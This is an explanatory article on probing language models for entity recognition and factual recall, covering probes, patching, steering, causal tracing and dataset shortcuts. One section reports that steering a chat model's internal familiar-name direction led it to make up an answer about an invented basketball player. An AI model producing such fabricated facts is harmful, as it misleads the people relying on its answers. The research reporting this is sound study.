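# Probing language models for the entities they recall and the facts that identify them

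## What an entity probe tests

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute which word is likely to come next. An entity probe examines those numbers for signs that the text has led the model to recall a particular entity, which can be any person, place, work or thing that a text can be about. Researchers use these probes to estimate what a model has stored about an entity before the model writes anything about it. They also use them to work out whether a wrong answer comes from missing information or from information that the model failed to use.

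*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" as its running example. The singer is Stevie Wonder and his mother's name was Lula, but the prompt contains neither name. This example raises four questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others. Does the model recognise the title 'Superstition'? Does the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" bring up Stevie Wonder? Which facts about Stevie Wonder does the model encode? If it goes on to write "Stevie Wonder", do those words refer to him?

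### Four questions, four answers

Entity recognition requires the least of a model, only an internal signal that a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. One signal switches on at the end of "Michael Jordan", another at the end of the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and the same pair separates the Beatles song 'Yellow Submarine' from an invented 'Turquoise Submarine'. Because a single signal covers basketball players, films, songs and cities, it can't identify which one is named. A model could register 'Superstition' as a familiar title without storing who sang it.

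Entity recall is the retrieval of a particular entity from a mention, which is any name or description that stands for it. Yang and colleagues compared prompts that describe Stevie Wonder with near copies that describe someone else, such as the singer of 'Thriller', and checked whether his name scored higher inside the model for the right description. In Llama 2, an open model family from Meta, it did about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then artificially strengthened the recall. The model's answer moved towards the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in only 60% of cases, which suggests that a model can recall the right person and still make little use of the information it stores about his mother.

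A model can also give a correct fact without recall. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored Lindgren's birthplace or guessed from a Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that the output is the same in both cases. This is one reason to look inside the model instead of just marking its answers.

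A model encodes a fact if an investigator can recover it from the model's internal numbers or by some query. It uses the fact only if changing those numbers changes the output. Many people may share an attribute, such as singing for a living or coming from Michigan, while an identifying fact, or a set of facts taken together, is true of only one entity. The difference matters for reference because, on the description theory, a leading theory, a name refers to whatever fits the facts a speaker associates with it, and facts that fit thousands of people don't determine whom the name refers to.

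Whether the words "Stevie Wonder" refer to the man is a separate question from whether a model recalls him. The words on a concert poster refer to him, although a poster can't recall anything. The causal-historical theory, the main rival to the description theory, ties reference to the chain of uses through which a speaker got the name, so someone who has merely overheard it could refer to him without knowing any identifying fact. If this theory is right, finding nothing about Stevie Wonder in a model doesn't settle whether the model's uses of his name refer to him. For anyone who doubts that a model is a speaker at all, finding a great deal about him doesn't settle it either.

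### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon", an example from Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. Each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers) from a lookup table, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Its MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there:

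$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model yields 480 hidden states, and anyone building a probe has to choose among them.

The order of the prompt matters because information only travels forward through the text. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the hidden state at the end of the song title comes after "The mother of", so it could already hold information about mothers as well as the singer. If the question comes after the description, the hidden state at the title cannot depend on the question.

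To produce a word, the model takes the hidden state at the last token after the last layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2, so the product $W_U h$ is a list of 50,000 scores. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. (Most models also rescale the vector just before this step.)

An investigator can do the same multiplication at an intermediate layer, at any token. This method is called the logit lens, and Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe it as pausing the model's computation early. The results are often easy to read. When Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied it to the name "Joe Montana" in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the top words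 included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". For "Sukarno", the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 gave "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which seem to describe the region more than the person. The method is convenient because it needs no training, but Geva and colleagues warn that it only approximates what a hidden state contains, especially in early layers.

### Probes, patching and steering

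A linear probe swaps the fixed unembedding matrix for a small classifier that the investigator trains to answer one question. Suppose the question is whether a name belongs to a musician. The investigator runs the model on a few thousand names, records the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each name after some chosen layer, and labels it $y = 1$ for a musician and $y = 0$ for anybody else. Logistic regression, the usual choice, gives the probability of the label as

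$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for every number in $h$, and $b$ is a single offset. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average over all names of

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)\,\big]$$

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Nothing else changes. The language model stays frozen, all its billions of parameters included, and the recorded hidden states stay as they were. Geometrically, the probe places one flat boundary in the space of hidden states and asks which side a name falls on. The investigator then scores it on names left out of training, against a baseline such as always giving the commoner label. A score no better than the baseline is a null result.

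Gottesman and Geva trained a probe closely related to this classifier. It averages the hidden states of three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up the model, and outputs $\sigma(\theta \cdot z)$, where $z$ is that average and $\theta$ the trained weights. They trained it to predict the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly, using squared error instead of the logistic loss. On entities outside the training set, its estimates correlated with the true share at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models of up to 13 billion parameters. Wikipedia page views, an obvious substitute for the probe, correlated at 0.25 to 0.32. The probe extracts a good deal of information from the model's processing of a name alone, but it estimates only how many questions about Napoleon, for example, the model will answer correctly, not which ones.

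A successful probe shows that a model encodes a property, but not that the model uses it, because the weights that extract the property are part of the probe rather than the model. Testing whether the model uses the property requires an intervention, and two kinds recur throughout this research.

Patching means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observing the effect on the output. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) took prompts such as one asking for the capital of France and replaced the hidden state at "France" with the one recorded at "Japan". Swapping the states in an early layer changed the output to match the new entity in 90 to 100% of trials.

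Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a direction that the investigator believes represents a property and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The chat version of Gemma 2 declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. After Ferrando and colleagues added the direction for familiar names, the model made up an answer.

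### The account of recall that most probes assume

Why read the last token of a name, and why in the middle layers? The habit goes back largely to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the answer got lost. In a third run they kept the noise but patched in a single clean hidden state from the undamaged run. The gain from that one state is its indirect effect:

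$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{noise, one clean state}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at the last token of the name after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored the MLP and attention contributions separately, the recovery at that token peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up stored facts when the model reaches the end of a name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

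Geva and colleagues traced how information reaches the last token of the prompt in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They blocked that token from attending to selected earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, rather than adding noise. Blocking attention to the words that state the relation ("is owned by") had its effect first, in lower layers, and reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject had the most effect in the middle and upper layers, reducing the probability by up to 60%. The last token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

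They also looked at what accumulates on the name in the meantime. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring words at the name's last token also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. In 68% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention update to the query's last token had the model's eventual answer as its top word. Just before that, the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the hidden state of the name, so a logit lens limited to the top 50 words would often have missed it.

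For a simple prompt such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", the whole account runs roughly as follows:

1. Attention heads in the early layers gather "Stevie" and "Wonder" into the hidden state at the last token of the name. Ferrando and colleagues saw this step in Gemma 2, at 2 and 9 billion parameters.
2. MLPs in the early and middle layers add attributes to that state, most of which the prompt doesn't ask for.
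3. Attention heads in later layers carry the requested attribute to the final "is", where the model turns it into a word.

The 'Superstition' prompt would need something like this twice over, from song to singer and from singer to mother.

### How later work has qualified it

Both founding studies kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and treated a correct answer as a recalled fact. Saynova and colleagues re-examined the 1,209 prompts behind the GPT-2 results and judged that 510 of them probably rest on surface cues, such as a Swedish name. They also doubted that the model had memorised 365 of the facts, since few people look up their subjects on Wikipedia. When they built cleaner sets of prompts, for GPT-2 and for Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, recall still depended on the middle MLPs, while guesses and answers based on surface cues relied more on late MLPs at the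 end of the prompt. The founding studies' account therefore holds only for correct answers that come from recall.

Even genuine recall seems to have more than one source. Chughtai and colleagues, working mainly on the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, studied prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read only the subject and raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome". Others read only "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. "Italy" gets the highest score because the contributions from both groups add up. The heads that read the subject also raise the scores of related words that don't answer the question, such as "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. If an entity probe relied on output scores, it would be hard to tell how much of a right answer came from the entity.

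The roles of MLPs and attention vary more between models than they first appeared to. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models and found the original pattern in GPT and Llama. In Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. This probably matters less for probing than for theory, because a probe reads the hidden state, which combines the outputs of both.

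Meng and colleagues supported their account of where facts are located by rewriting the weights of one middle MLP, which made GPT-2 place the Space Needle in Paris. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time and found that such edits succeed about equally well whether or not the noise experiment, known as causal tracing, places the fact in the edited layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Tracing may still be right about where information sits, but it isn't a guide to where to intervene, and it would be rash to expect a probe score to be a better one.

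The effect of an entity's representation on the output also depends on token position and layer. Agarwal's swap of Japan for France worked almost every time at the country's own token in early layers, but copying over the state at the end of the prompt in those layers worked in only about 2.4% of trials. In late layers, the success rate was 88 to 97% at the end of the prompt and 2 to 4% at the country's token. A probe can therefore find an entity at its own token in early layers, before the state that produces the next word depends on it.

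A name's hidden state at a given layer also varies with the prompt. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts whose answer depends on a date, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". When they patched the hidden state at the subject's last token from a run with one year into a run with another, the score of the object that was correct in the first year rose, the competing object's score fell, and the other candidates' scores barely changed. The year had therefore already affected the hidden state at the name. Information about the year also reached the end of the prompt by a separate route that bypassed the name, and most queries relied on both routes. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

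Almost all the evidence for the account comes from short sentences that name their subject explicitly, and models perform worse when the subject isn't named. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares direct questions with questions that reach the same fact through a context, and reports that recall is consistently worse through context, though the drop is smaller in larger models. Yang and colleagues, who tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, also found that larger models were better at getting from a description to the entity, but not at using that entity's facts. None of this work tested the frontier models of 2026, in which both the stages and the failures may look different. The facts in these experiments are also mostly attributes that many entities share, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle, so recalling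 one doesn't show that a model knows what distinguishes the entity from others.

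## Choosing the entities and the facts to test

Attributes that many people share can still identify someone if a test combines enough of them. How many is enough? Take a made-up population of 1,048,576 people. That number is $2^{20}$, so twenty yes-or-no answers, each halving the remaining candidates, single out one person. In the language of information theory, the identification takes 20 bits. An attribute with $k$ equally common values supplies $\log_2 k$ bits. If this population has 64 professions, 128 birth years and 128 countries, all uniformly distributed and independent of one another, then the three attributes jointly supply what the identification needs:

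$$\log_2 64 + \log_2 128 + \log_2 128 = 6 + 7 + 7 = 20$$

A person's profession narrows the candidates to 16,384 people. Adding the birth year narrows them to 128, and adding the country leaves one. A probe that recovered everyone's profession correctly would still leave 16,383 other candidates for each person.

This is an optimistic illustration because it gives each combination of values to exactly one person. If the attributes were assigned at random, only about 37% of people would have a unique combination, and raising that to 99% would require a fourth attribute with 128 values. The values of real attributes are also unevenly distributed and correlated. A value that a fraction $p$ of people share supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a profession practised by a quarter of the people in a dataset supplies only 2 bits, and native language adds little information once the country is known. Many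 people also have more than one profession. Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting as Probing*, extracted facts from OpenAI's GPT-3 using a dataset whose profession questions had more than seven correct answers per person on average.

The chance of at least one error rises quickly as probes are combined. Suppose that three probes recover profession, birth year and country, that each is right for 80% of people, and that their errors are independent. All three are then right for only $0.8^3 = 0.512$, or about 51%, of people. In the population above, every wrong profile fits somebody else perfectly, so these probes would describe the wrong person about half the time. If the errors aren't independent, the share of correct profiles could be anything from 40%, when no two errors fall on the same person, to 80%, when the errors always coincide. The investigator therefore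 has to count how often every attribute is right for the same entity, because the probes' separate scores don't determine this share.

Some facts identify an entity on their own. For example, being the capital of France identifies Paris. The standard datasets contain few such facts. Many of these datasets follow LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a 2019 benchmark by Petroni and colleagues. LAMA stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (Dante, place of birth, Florence) and turns it into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". Its most widely used part covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, with up to 1,000 triples for each. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) points out that only two of those relations, "capital" and "capital of", pair one subject with one object, so a model could do very well on the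 other relations without storing any fact that identifies an entity on its own.

A relation can allow only one answer per subject without identifying the subject. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built over a million true and false statements from 37 relations. They chose relations in which a subject normally has one true object, because only then is a swapped object sure to be false. Their false statement about Bruce Darnell is that he served in the United States Marine Corps, and the true one is that he served in the Army. The label is reliable, but the true statement doesn't identify Darnell, because millions of people have served in the Army.

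### Famous, obscure, new and invented entities

A model's knowledge of an entity depends heavily on how often people write about it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) measured this with PopQA, 14,000 questions on 16 relations, using monthly Wikipedia page views as the measure of popularity. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every relation. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored only 19%, so scale had helped mainly with popular entities. These models all date from 2022 or earlier. Today's models probably know about more obscure entities, but popularity very likely still matters.

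A test that uses only celebrities overstates what the model has stored about people in general. Fame can also correlate with the property a probe is meant to detect. If the musicians in a dataset are stars and the other people are minor officials, a "musician" probe could score well by detecting which names are familiar. Wu and Wei avoid an excess of famous subjects by sampling from each tenth of the fame distribution. An investigator can also choose groups of similar fame for the probe to tell apart. Page views are only a proxy for what a particular model has stored, so Ferrando and colleagues labeled entities as known or unknown based on the model's own answers.

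Invented names provide a comparison, because a model can't have stored facts about someone who doesn't exist. If a probe "recovers" an invented person's nationality, it must be using the name or something the probe learned in its own training. It is hard to invent a name that no real person has. Plenty of real people are presumably named Wilson Brown, like the invented basketball player in the steering experiment. The invented names should also resemble the real ones in length and origin, or the probe may just separate odd names from ordinary ones.

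Researchers can also teach a model about invented people, as experiments with synthetic biographies do on a larger scale. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) further trained three open models on 50 pairs of fictional people. The people in each pair shared four facts, and the researchers varied how often the training text linked one of those facts to one person rather than the other. The more uneven this exposure was, the more the fact shifted the model's answers towards the person it had appeared with more often. With real people, researchers usually have to estimate such exposure from page views or samples of web text.

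Entities that became known only after a model's training data ends have real names and real facts, but the model can't have read about them. Their names may still appear in the training data if something else had the name first. GPT-2 came out in 2019, four years before the film *Oppenheimer*, but its training text could easily have mentioned the physicist, so a strong probe response to the title would not be evidence that the model recalls the film.

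The same problem arises whenever two entities share a name. Wikidata gives every entity its own identifier, so a dataset built on it records which Michael Jordan a question is about, but the model receives only the text of the question. When Mallen and colleagues reused an older dataset without such identifiers, they kept the 82% of questions whose subject matched exactly one Wikidata entry. The remaining questions are useful for testing whether a model distinguishes entities with the same name, as long as the prompt makes clear which one is meant. If they are included in an ordinary test, an answer marked wrong may be correct for another entity with that name.

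Entities with several names cause the opposite problem. One of Wu and Wei's test statements says that Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand. They are better known as Katy Perry and Russell Brand, perhaps to most models as well as most readers, so a null result on the birth name wouldn't show that the model has nothing stored about the singer. (The dataset also labels the statement true, although the couple divorced in 2012, which is a good reason to avoid facts that change.) Answers have variant names too. When Alivanistos and colleagues looked up their system's answers in Wikidata's lists of alternative names, its test-set F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.676 to 0.689. The average gain is small, but checking alternative names could decide the result for an entity that usually goes by a nickname.

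### When the name gives the answer away

A name can suggest a person's nationality, native language or sex to a reader who has never heard of them. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) found that BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks, uses names in this way. It correctly gave French as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais. But it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname, and English for Annick Alane, also a French speaker. These errors make the correct answer for Marais weaker evidence that BERT recalled a fact about him.

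To find out how much such guesses had raised scores on LAMA, Poerner and colleagues removed the questions with helpful names in two passes. They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all triples and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth or death, they then gave BERT each part of the person's name separately, in prompts such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". They deleted the original question if BERT's top three predictions included its correct answer. This removed 58% of the native-language questions and 56% of those on nationality. The remaining questions form LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names".

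The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top answer was right, averaged over relations.

| Model | All questions | Answer not in the name | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT, large size | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT, base size, with an entity vector instead of the name | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

BERT lost roughly a quarter to a third of its score. That alone doesn't prove that it had been guessing, because the remaining questions might just be harder. The last row makes that explanation unlikely. There, Poerner and colleagues replaced the name with a vector for the entity, derived from Wikipedia, so that BERT never saw the spelling, and the score hardly changed.

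The filter has drawbacks. It removes the question about Jean Marais whether or not BERT had stored the answer, because a correct reply would be weak evidence either way. It also depends on BERT's associations, so anyone testing another model should run it again with that model. Simpler filters can also miss spelling clues. Wu and Wei dropped every triple whose subject and object share a word, but their test set still includes the statement that the given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi. On the given-name relation, a classifier given one statement at a time separated true statements from false ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and Wei kept those items in the test set and reported the problem.

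One rough check, which needs no filter, is to see whether accuracy falls as the entities become more obscure, as it should if the model has to recall the answers. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about countries stayed high across the whole range of popularity, and they took this as a sign that the models were using clues in the names.

### When part of the question is enough

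Two-step questions, such as the one about the mother of the singer of 'Superstition', give a model more ways to answer without recalling the intermediate step. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall 1984 and then the United States as that year's host. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" must appear together in many documents, and a model could link the two without recalling the year. It could also ignore her and name a country that often hosts the Olympics.

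The researchers tried to close both routes. They chose combinations of facts that people rarely write about together, and dropped cases where the name reveals the middle step, such as the country of the University of Washington. This produced about 100,000 test cases. They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and removed every case in which any name for the starting entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer, which left 7,232 cases.

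Yang and colleagues ran a final check separately for each model. They removed the specific information from the prompt, so that the Olympics question, for example, mentioned "the person" instead of Johansson. If the model answered both this version and the full question correctly, they excluded the case for that model. They scored the remaining cases only where the model could answer each of the two steps separately.

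The models' average score was about three times as high on a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but none of these precautions. Shortcuts probably explain much of that gap. Some of it may come from fame, since entities that appear in many documents are also more likely to appear in the same document as the answer.

The precautions also changed what the test measures. In about 96% of the surviving cases, the intermediate step is a year, and the question typically asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year somebody was born. The intermediate step is a country in only 166 cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the best of the 41 models tested, got 8.4% and 7.6% of the eligible questions right overall. They got 82.6% and 84.5% right on the country questions, but only 6.7% and 5.7% on the year questions, so the overall figure mostly reflects how hard the year questions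 are. Both models date from 2024, so even the low scores may not hold for current models.

### Keeping the test entities out of training

Like the language model, a trained probe can use shortcuts, because it can learn answers from its training examples. Testing it on held-out questions doesn't prevent this if the same entities appear in both the training and test sets.

Tong and colleagues show how much it can matter whether questions about the same person appear in both the training and test sets. They used several questions about each of many scientists, and trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from the hidden states behind an answer whether it was right. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored 0.765 when all questions about a person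 were kept in the same set (their table gives this figure, but their text gives 0.730). The same kind of probe scored 0.904 when questions were split individually. With that split, if Llama is usually right about a particular chemist, the probe can learn to recognise the chemist instead of detecting whether an answer is correct. This may not explain the whole increase, because the test sets were also drawn in different ways.

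Holding out an entity means holding out all of its names. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a test of recognising entities from clues in personal reminiscences, assigns each entity to training, development or test and verifies that the three lists don't overlap. It also searches the texts for each entity's Wikidata aliases, and discarded 25 of 25,161 candidates. GPT-4o audited 500 test candidates by a looser standard and flagged 34 as possible leaks. Some may be false alarms, but a search for exact names can't catch a clue that uses other words.

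Entities can also be linked through their facts. In *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark on conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, the answer to one question is often the main entity of another. Of its 605 factual questions, 412 belong to groups of connected or near-identical questions, and *MemToC* keeps each group together when splitting the data. Similarly, a question about who sang 'Superstition' belongs on the same side of the split as one about Stevie Wonder's mother.

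Training facts can help predict test facts even when the two sets share no entities or linked facts. Researchers long assumed otherwise, expecting that learning that Dante came from Florence would reveal nothing about where John Donne came from. Zhong and colleagues showed this by fitting two very simple classifiers, with no language model involved, to a separate set of Wikidata facts and testing them on LAMA. The first always gave the most common answer for the relation and was right 17.3% of the time. The second also used the words in the subject's name and was right 24.6% of the time. It reached 62% on manufacturers because it had learned from other cars that a name containing "Chevrolet" goes with Chevrolet. A probe trained on the same facts could learn the same regularities, so any probe score should be reported beside a text-only baseline.

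Holding out whole relations removes this kind of help. Wu and Wei train their probes to tell true statements from false ones on some relations and test them on others, so information about which carmakers are common doesn't help at test time. This works because "true" has the same meaning for every relation. A probe that predicts profession, however, can't be scored on birthplaces. In such cases the investigator can at least keep the test facts out of the training set. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models store but don't express, trains and tests on the same relations but filters out training questions whose facts overlap with the test set.

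Some attributes allow an intermediate test. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict places' locations from their names, and other probes to predict dates. They worried that a model might store only a city's country, and that the probe could learn each country's location from its training labels. So they held out whole countries and states when testing locations, and whole decades when testing dates. The predictions got worse, especially for places, but stayed clearly better than chance, which suggests that the models encode some geography beyond country membership.

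A failure on held-out material is harder to interpret. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most linear probes trained to detect correct answers on one dataset did poorly on others. The weight vectors of different probes mostly pointed in very different directions, and transfer succeeded only where they were aligned. A probe that fails on a new relation may therefore have relied on a shortcut in the old one, or the model may encode the new facts along a direction the probe never learned. Training a second probe on the new relation, with its own held-out entities, helps to distinguish between these explanations.

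## Testing whether a model recognises a name

To test recognition, an investigator first needs to know which names the model ought to recognise. Ferrando and colleagues used the model's own answers to determine this. They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 for several attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. They then compared the answers with Wikidata's by approximate string matching. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Of the remaining entities, they used 50% to find a signal, 10% for tuning and 40% for testing. For each entity they recorded the hidden state at the last token of its name.

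### Finding a feature for familiar names

The usual next step would be to train a linear probe on these labels. Ferrando and colleagues instead searched through features that a sparse autoencoder had already found. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list. Researchers use it because a model seems to represent many more properties than a hidden state has numbers, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning of its own. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns the hidden state $h$ into a list $a$ with one activation per feature. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

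$$a = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves the others as they are. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, so $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active, plus a fixed offset. Training minimises

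$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2. These had been trained on ordinary text without labels for known and unknown entities. The researchers used the labels only to choose among existing features, which leaves less room for shortcuts than training a new classifier would.

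A feature fires on a name if its activation there is above zero. If feature $j$ fires on a share $f_j^{\text{known}}$ of the known entities and a share $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ of the unknown ones, its separation score for known entities is

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that fires on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75 (0.80 − 0.05). Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown entities.

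A high score on players alone could come from a feature for famous athletes. To find something more general, Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score separately for each type of entity $t$, kept each feature's lowest score, and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \, \min_t \, s_{j,t}^{\text{known}}$$

If one feature scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities, and another scores 0.5 on all four, the rule picks the second. The search covered every layer and excluded features that fire on more than 2% of randomly sampled tokens, since those probably respond to something other than names. The middle layers gave the best scores, peaking around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. This search found the two signals that separate 'Yellow Submarine' from 'Turquoise Submarine', one for familiar names and one for unfamiliar names.

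### New songs and predictable words

If the features track what a model learned in training, the familiar-name feature should rarely fire on the titles of songs released later. Ferrando and colleagues tested this with the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, too late for the models to have learned about them. The models included Llama 3.1, for which the researchers had repeated the search for features with another set of autoencoders. The table gives the share of titles on which each feature fired.

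| Model | Familiar-name feature | Unfamiliar-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 13% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. Some of the 22% may be new songs with old titles, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the titles could overlap with the training data. The unfamiliar-name feature is less reliable than the examples suggest. In the smaller Gemma, at least 41% of the titles activate neither feature, so if one feature is inactive, the other isn't necessarily active.

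The features might also respond to predictable words rather than familiar entities. The word "Men" is easy to predict after "12 Angry", whereas the last word of an obscure title is not. Ferrando and colleagues correlated the features' activations with the probability that the model had assigned to each token in a large sample of web text. No correlation exceeded 0.07, so they concluded that predictability can't explain the features.

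This check is weaker than it looks because the familiar-name feature in the smaller Gemma fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that rarely fires can hardly correlate strongly with something that varies across all tokens. If it fired with the same strength every time, its correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it fires on are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The unfamiliar-name feature had a correlation of zero, although the tokens it fires on tended to be somewhat less predictable than average. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable.

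### Changing the features

Features that separate two groups of names may still have no effect on what the model writes. Ferrando and colleagues tested for an effect in the chat versions of the models, which Google and Meta had trained to decline some questions they can't answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, such as a statement that the model can't access the information. Then they steered the model by adding one feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

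Adding the unfamiliar-name direction made the smaller Gemma refuse almost every question, for all four types of entity. It could also make the model refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the familiar-name direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, so the invented answer about Wilson Brown is an example of the weaker effect. In Llama 3.1, the familiar-name direction didn't lower it at all.

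They also removed the unfamiliar-name direction altogether. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden state, they subtracted the part that lies along the unit vector $d$:

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d$$

After this change no part of the model can write in that direction. Refusals became much less common. This is better evidence than steering gives that the model normally uses the direction, because the change adds nothing unusually large to the hidden state. The effects were similar but smaller in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

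The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the hidden state. They illustrate the effect of different strengths with a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the smaller Gemma. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At moderate strengths it declined to answer. At 500, within the range used in the main experiments, it began to describe Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths it renamed him Barnhart and produced fragments of text. Because adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model, they compared the results with those for ten randomly chosen features, added at the same layer and strength.

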